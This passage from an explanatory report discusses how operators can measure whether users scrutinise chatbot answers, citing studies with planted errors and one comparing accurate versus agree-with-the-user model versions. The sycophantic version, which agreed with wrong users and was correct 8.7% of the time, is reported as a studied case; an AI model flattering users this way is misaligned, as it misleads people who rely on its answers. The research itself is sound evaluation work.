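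One human reviewer examined 200 messages with each label and agreed with 89% of the "checking" labels and 92% of the "challenging" ones. Nobody measured how many checks and challenges the model missed, or whether two people would agree on the labels. The logs also don't record what users do elsewhere, so a taxpayer who confirms the date on the IRS website without mentioning it may be counted as accepting the advice.

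More detailed logs can record copying, editing and switching between pages, as Liu, Zhou and colleagues did while 77 people completed three tasks with a model whose answers contained planted errors. In the trip-planning task, people who relied heavily on the wrong advice typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. More careful users copied and pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text afterwards. The researchers say they have too little data to build a predictive model, and the 15-minute limit may have encouraged copying.

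Questioning the chatbot doesn't always protect people from its errors. In a task ranking survival equipment, some of the people who relied most on the planted errors had paused, typed follow-up questions and then accepted the chatbot's justification for its answer. Biswas and Lin's method would count many such questions as scrutiny. Suspicion alone also did little in Zheng and colleagues' study, where people who only suspected that something was wrong accepted the faulty paragraph 90% of the time, compared with 24% for those who later said they had noticed the specific error.

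If users challenge fewer answers after correction, the answers may contain fewer errors, or users may have stopped looking for them. To find out which, human reviewers should label a random sample of the answers users received, and the operator should compare how often users questioned the wrong ones before and after correction. A question shows only that the user had doubts, so the operator still needs to find out what some users did.

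### Why satisfaction ratings mislead

Ratings are the easiest outcome to collect, but people may rate an answer highly for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared three versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful, another was told to agree with the user even when the user was wrong, and the third had no special instruction. They first tested how accurately each version answered factual questions when a simulated user pressed a wrong answer. Then 200 people each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions.

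| Version | Correct under pressure | Satisfaction (out of 5) | Trust (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | 3.76 | 3.73 |
| No special instruction | 59.6% | 4.41 | 4.26 |

The version that had to agree with users was correct only 8.7% of the time, yet people were more satisfied with it than with the accurate version. They didn't rate it significantly higher than the ordinary model. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, so the results don't show that people knowingly preferred wrong answers. Users may also have disliked the accurate version's tone rather than its disagreement.

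Zheng and colleagues measured satisfaction and reliance on wrong advice in the same experiment. Half of their 180 participants answered two questions about their preferences before the assistant made a recommendation. In both groups, two of every three recommendations broke one of the stated requirements. People who answered the questions were more satisfied and felt better understood, but they spent less time reviewing each answer (55 seconds compared with 81). They accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% in the other group. They also accepted more of the sound ones (76% compared with 61%), so they were more accepting in general. The recommendations they received also matched their stated preferences, so the questions may not account for the whole effect.

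Corrected advice often contains unwelcome news, such as a tax deadline in April when the draft said October. An operator that chose between the corrected and uncorrected versions by user satisfaction might keep the wrong date. Operators should still collect ratings, because people who dislike a service may stop using it, but should not use them to decide which version to launch.
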